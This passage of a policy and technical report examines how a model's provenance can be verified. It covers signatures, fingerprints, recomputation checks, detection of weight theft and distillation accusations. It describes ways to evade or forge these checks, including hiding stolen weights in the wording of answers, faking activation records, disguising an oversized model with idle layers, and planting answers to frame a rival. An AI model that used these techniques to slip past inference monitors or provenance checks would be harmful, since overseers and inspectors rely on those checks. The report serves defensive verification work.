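Finlayson and colleagues compare their signature to a message authentication code, in which sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a tag for each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the tag. In their signature scheme, the ellipse is the key. In their example, the law requires companies to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sues over a harmful output and the company denies producing it, the third party can check who is right.

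The third party could also have forged the output, because anyone who knows the ellipse well enough to check outputs can also forge them. Its evidence is therefore reliable only if it is honest and keeps the ellipse secure. If the ellipse leaks, the company can plausibly deny any output that nobody recorded before the leak. The company could also cheat by handing over the wrong ellipse. To prevent this, the third party should test the ellipse on outputs it has collected from the public service without telling the company.

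Public-key signatures on weight files avoid this problem, since the key that checks a signature cannot create one. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) applies the same idea to text, using a secret key to add the watermark and a separate key to check it. A company has to add such a watermark, whereas nearly every language model already has an ellipse.

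## 2024–2026: provenance claims in compute governance and weight security

Evidence of where a model came from has at least five uses. Security teams want to trace stolen weights, and customers want to know that a service runs the model it advertises. Developers want to support accusations that rivals distilled their models, and lawmakers want to restrict models by country of origin. The fifth use is in compute governance, the control of AI through the chips and computing power it needs. Inspectors enforcing a compute governance agreement would have to check which models a developer has trained and is running.

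The table shows who would want to defeat a test in each case, and what else a verifier could rely on.

| Use | Who gains from evasion | Who gains from forgery | What the verifier can see | Suitable test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing stolen weights | The thief | A company that wants to accuse a rival, or a criminal selling worthless weights as stolen ones | Weights if the thief publishes them, answers if the thief sells access | Weight comparison or secret prompts | Access logs and a dated hash of the original |
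| Checking declared training or deployment | A developer hiding a banned model | A developer who wants a banned model to look like a permitted one | Whatever the agreement allows | Weight comparison for training, recomputation for deployment | Training records, chip and electricity use |
| Checking an advertised model | A provider hiding a cheap substitute | The same provider | Answers, plus random seeds if the provider cooperates | Equality test or recomputation | Tests of capability |
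| Supporting a distillation accusation | The developer who copied | A company that wants sanctions on a competitor | Both models' answers, sometimes weights | Style comparison or planted answers | Account, payment and network records |
| Applying a country-of-origin rule | A supplier hiding a restricted base model | A supplier imitating an approved base model | Weights, if the buyer insists | Weight comparison | Training records and a list of the model's components |

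### Tracing stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), examines how AI companies can prevent theft of their model weights. It describes 38 attack methods and five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. RAND puts "planning for harm mitigation in case the model is exfiltrated" outside the study's focus. Fingerprints become useful only after a theft, so RAND's advice on prevention is not an endorsement of them. RAND (2026) extended the framework beyond weights.

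RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the Mistral leak. The weight test by Zhu and colleagues later showed that the leaked Mistral model descended from Llama 2, but no fingerprint could have shown how the file leaked.

The tests available to a model's owner depend on what the thief does with the weights. If the thief posts them online, the owner can compare hashes and then the weights themselves. If the thief sells access, the owner can only query the model. A government that stole a model for its own intelligence agencies would probably run it in private, leaving the owner with nothing to test.

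Searching for a stolen model among public ones also produces many false matches. Suppose a company compares its model with a million others, using a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. About 100 models that aren't copies will match. If one of the million is a stolen copy and the test detects 95% of copies, any given match has less than a 1% chance of being the copy.

Published experiments are too small to establish even that false-alarm rate. If a test gives no false alarms in n independent comparisons, the true rate could still be about 3/n. TrFP, the fingerprint that follows a text through a model's layers, gave none in 672 comparisons of unrelated models. Even if these comparisons were all independent, its true rate could be about 0.45%, or 4,500 false matches per million comparisons of unrelated models.

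The company can narrow the list by running a different kind of test on the matches. If the second test has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about one of the 100 false matches will remain. The company would still have to show that the match resulted from theft. A cloud partner or licensed customer may have had the weights legitimately, and a former employee may have leaked them years earlier. Access logs are better evidence of how someone obtained the weights than any comparison of the weights themselves.

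### Recomputing a sample of answers

A verifier who has a trusted copy of the advertised model can check a service by repeating some of its work. This is difficult because the same model on the same software does not always give the same answer. In one experiment, researchers sent a Qwen 3 model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely token. Rounding errors vary with how busy the processors are, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

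Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that tolerates these errors. When a model writes, its software usually adds random noise to each token's logit and chooses the token with the highest total:

total = logit + T × noise,

where T is the temperature. A short number called a seed determines all the noise, so if the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should choose the same tokens.

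For example, suppose T is 1, "cat" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and "dog" has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the provider should return "dog". If it returned "cat", the gap is 0.3. Rounding errors could easily reverse a gap of 0.001 but are unlikely to reverse one of 0.3. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs on trusted hardware.

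Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Using only 300 tokens, the check almost perfectly distinguished the full model from a copy whose weights were compressed to 4 bits. The equality test by Gao and colleagues needed about 250 answers and was less reliable.

It should also be very hard to pass recomputation with a cheap model that imitates an expensive one, as in the GhostPrint attack. The imitator would have to match the expensive model's choice of token almost every time, not just its style, so the easiest way to pass is probably to run the expensive model itself. If the imitator matched 90% of tokens, a 300-token answer would contain about 30 mismatches. An answer from the expensive model would contain about six, with a standard deviation of 2.4 if mismatches are independent.

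The verifier needs much less computing power than the provider. A model writes an answer one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once, which is often three to five times as efficient. Checking 1% of answers would therefore take roughly 0.2–0.3% of the computation needed to produce them all. If a provider faked one answer in 100, a random sample of 300 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time. The provider has to commit to the answers and seeds before learning which ones the verifier will check.

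Most customers can't do this with a closed model, because they have neither the weights nor the seeds. With an open model, they can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, and compare the provider's answers with those from their own copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this for several services running Llama 3.1 8B. A dishonest provider could evade this check by sending only zero-temperature requests to the real model.

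A failed check does not prove fraud, because bugs and hardware differences can also change a model's outputs. Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its service had kept the most likely tokens from appearing and had gone unnoticed for weeks. When Moonshot compared companies serving its open model Kimi K2, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for two types of Nvidia processor, they had trouble detecting a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one Qwen model.

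### Fingerprints of a model's internal activity

The provider can instead send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues' version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, and no shared seed, but it is much easier to forge. A provider who has the real model can run text from any source through it and record the resulting activity. The record will be valid even though the real model chose none of the words. The provider could save money by having a cheap model write the answer, because processing finished text takes less compute than generating it.

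A zero-knowledge proof could show that the provider did the calculation correctly. But at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

None of these methods shows where the weights came from. A company can run a stolen model quite honestly and pass every check.

### Catching theft through the model's answers

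Recomputation can also help prevent the theft of model weights. An attacker who controls a company's server could smuggle the weights out gradually by hiding information in the wording of the model's answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose recomputing the answers on a separate, trusted server. In their experiments with one Qwen model, this limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

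If the 0.01% false-positive rate applies to each token, 250 honest answers of 200 tokens each would produce about five false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm based on Rinberg and colleagues' rule, and it went off in nearly every honest series of 250 answers.

Their own monitor combines evidence from successive answers into a score. The score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a mismatch that is rare in honest answers, and falls when it doesn't. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. The updates are designed so that an honest server's score does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating what honest answers look like brings the total false-alarm probability to at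 most 1%.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models. Honest answers differed from the recomputed ones on 0.40–1.75% of tokens. The monitor never gave a false alarm, and it caught every simulated thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed and leaked information very slowly could escape detection for at least 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, such a thief would need over 250 trillion tokens to steal a one-terabyte model, but could still steal something small, such as a password.

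The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the server software stay as they were during calibration. A company that updates its software every week would have to recalibrate after each update.

### Declared training runs and deployments

Under an agreement that limits AI development, inspectors could use recomputation to check that a data centre is running the models its operator declared. They would need a copy of the weights or a sealed server to run them on. A sample of declared answers can't reveal undeclared ones, though. An operator could give inspectors an honest record of half the data centre's work while running a secret model for the other half, so inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with the number of chips and the electricity used.

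Fingerprints are less helpful for checking a declared training run. If the agreement limits the size of training runs, a developer could start from a model secretly trained beyond the limit. The finished model would match its parent, but inspectors would have no copy of the parent to compare it with. A developer could also try to disguise an oversized model as a light modification of a permitted one, for example by adding idle layers with the permitted model's weights. The developer would have full control of the weights, plenty of time and probably a copy of the test.

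Training records are better evidence of provenance than fingerprints because inspectors can recompute parts of them. In South Korea's programme, which was in effect a small compute governance agreement, Upstage's training records settled the dispute over Solar.

### Accusations of distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to distil their models. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese laboratories, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection methods improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*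 (2026).

The most detailed official accusation came in a joint advisory published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and list the American models that several of these companies allegedly copied. For example, the agencies accuse Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

In their summary, the agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, networks and patterns of use, and to share what they find. They don't mention fingerprints or forgery. That advice makes sense given Anthropic's figures, which work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A single account with that many exchanges could belong to an ordinary customer, so investigators have to find what connects the accounts.

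Account records can show that somebody collected a large number of answers, but the agencies say the Chinese companies used proxies known as "transfer stations", which make it hard to tell who did it. A fingerprint can show that a model probably learned from those answers, but not how its developer got them. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations gives a model much of ChatGPT's style, and many such conversations are freely available online. Comparing weights is little use because distillation does not copy them.

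Planted answers could connect the two kinds of evidence. A company could give each suspicious group of accounts a different set of odd answers, commit to them with a dated hash, and later look for them in a competitor's model. The agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, but to make the answers less valuable for training rather than to identify the culprit.

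Even this evidence could mislead. Whoever ran the accounts could post the answers on public web pages, where another developer might collect them without knowing their origin. A company could also post its own planted answers to incriminate a competitor. The accuser would have to show that the planted answers had not appeared publicly before the competitor trained its model.

In October 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance on distillation attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

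### What counts as descent

Disputes about provenance depend partly on how it is defined. Under the Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules Cisco published with its fingerprinting toolkit, two models are related only if a chain of derivation connects their weights. Fine-tuning, merging, compression and copying all count as derivation, but having a similar architecture, the same training data or even the same random seed does not.

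Formal distillation also counts as descent, although it passes on no weights directly. Training on another model's text does not count by itself. This distinction is awkward because most of the accusations against Chinese companies concern text collected through online services, so people could agree on every fact about Kimi K3 and still disagree about whether it descends from Claude.

Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence that two models are related: the developer's own documents, a direct check of the weight files, and a respected analysis by a third party. If the evidence is unclear, Cisco treats the models as independent, because a false accusation does immediate harm. The post explaining the rules discusses people who hide a relationship between models, but not people who fake one.

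In *Models don't have passports* (2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues from Cisco and the company VAIL tested whether fingerprints agree with documented family relationships. They studied Nemotron, a family of models released by the American chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's documents, some Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from NVIDIA's own.

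Cisco compared weights, while VAIL compared fingerprints calculated from each model's logits on fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted the Qwen models among the 15 most similar of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and among the 100 most similar of the 1,159 in VAIL's.

| | Qwen share, Cisco | Qwen share, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to Nemotron models with Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
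| Nearest to those with NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Nearest to those with Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

In Cisco's catalogue, Qwen models were 1.74 times as common near the Qwen-based Nemotron models as in the catalogue as a whole (95% confidence interval 1.46–2.02). In VAIL's catalogue, the ratio was 1.89 (1.53–2.24). For all the Nemotron models together, the ratios were 1.27 in Cisco's catalogue, which was not clearly above 1, and 1.46 in VAIL's. Models from Google and Meta did not have unusually many Qwen neighbours.

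The averages agree with NVIDIA's documents, but they are a poor guide to individual models. In Cisco's results, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for Qwen-based models and for models with NVIDIA's own weights. In VAIL's, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours. This is partly because the researchers counted Qwen models of different sizes. A model built from one of them does not share weights with the others, so there is no reason for all of them to be close to it. Comparing a model directly with its suspected parent should work much better.

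VAIL's method also found more Qwen neighbours than expected for models with NVIDIA's own weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen to generate training data, which might explain the similarity, but the researchers could not rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

Chang and colleagues stress that similarity alone does not prove derivation. They name several innocent causes of a match, including shared data and shared teacher models, but do not discuss deliberate forgery. Their rule still gives some protection against forgery, because a match without supporting documents would only lead to further inquiry. A forger who also falsified the documents would be harder to stop.

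### Rules based on a model's country

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American companies' use of open Chinese models. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen write that anyone can download, adapt and rename a model, and that tracing the results is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment". They recommend a standard for documenting where models come from and a bill of materials listing each AI system's components. They would also ban Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

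According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the American developer of the coding tool Cursor built the tool's main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. The Trump administration has discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), though it was unclear whether the plan would go ahead.

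Nemotron shows why such rules need a precise definition. NVIDIA is American, so a ban based on the publisher's nationality would allow the Nemotron models built on Qwen. A ban based on the origin of the weights would exclude them, and one that also covered training data might exclude other Nemotron models. Applying these rules to Nemotron doesn't require a fingerprint, because NVIDIA has disclosed which base models it used. Fingerprints would matter for suppliers who conceal their base models. Cisco's practice of treating unclear cases as independent would benefit these suppliers, so a government buyer might prefer to reject models without adequate records.

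Approved lists would create a reason to forge. Suppose an agency accepts only models built on certain American ones, and a supplier submits a model that matches one of them. The test matches 95% of true descendants, and unrelated models match by chance once in a million. If chance were the only alternative, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95/0.000001, or 950,000. Now suppose there is also a 1% probability that a supplier whose model is not a true descendant has successfully forged the match. The ratio becomes

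0.95 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 95.

Making chance matches a thousand times rarer would leave the ratio at 95, because nearly all the remaining doubt comes from forgery. If the agency gave the supplier's claim a 10% chance of being true before the test, the match would raise that to about 91%. A ratio of 950,000 would raise it to over 99.99%. To get a ratio of even 10,000, the agency would have to reduce the probability of forgery to about 1 in 10,500. Looking for idle layers, using tests the supplier doesn't expect and recomputing parts of the training would help more than a larger benchmark.

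The agency may not need to know a model's ancestry. If it is worried about data reaching China, it should find out who runs the model and where. The House committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces this risk, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The agency can test for unsafe behaviour directly. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, Just Security reports.

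A model's ancestry matters more when a trait is difficult to test for or remove. *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese government's guidance of public opinion from them. A buyer who knew the base model would know to look for this, but would still have to test whether the trait had survived in the finished product.
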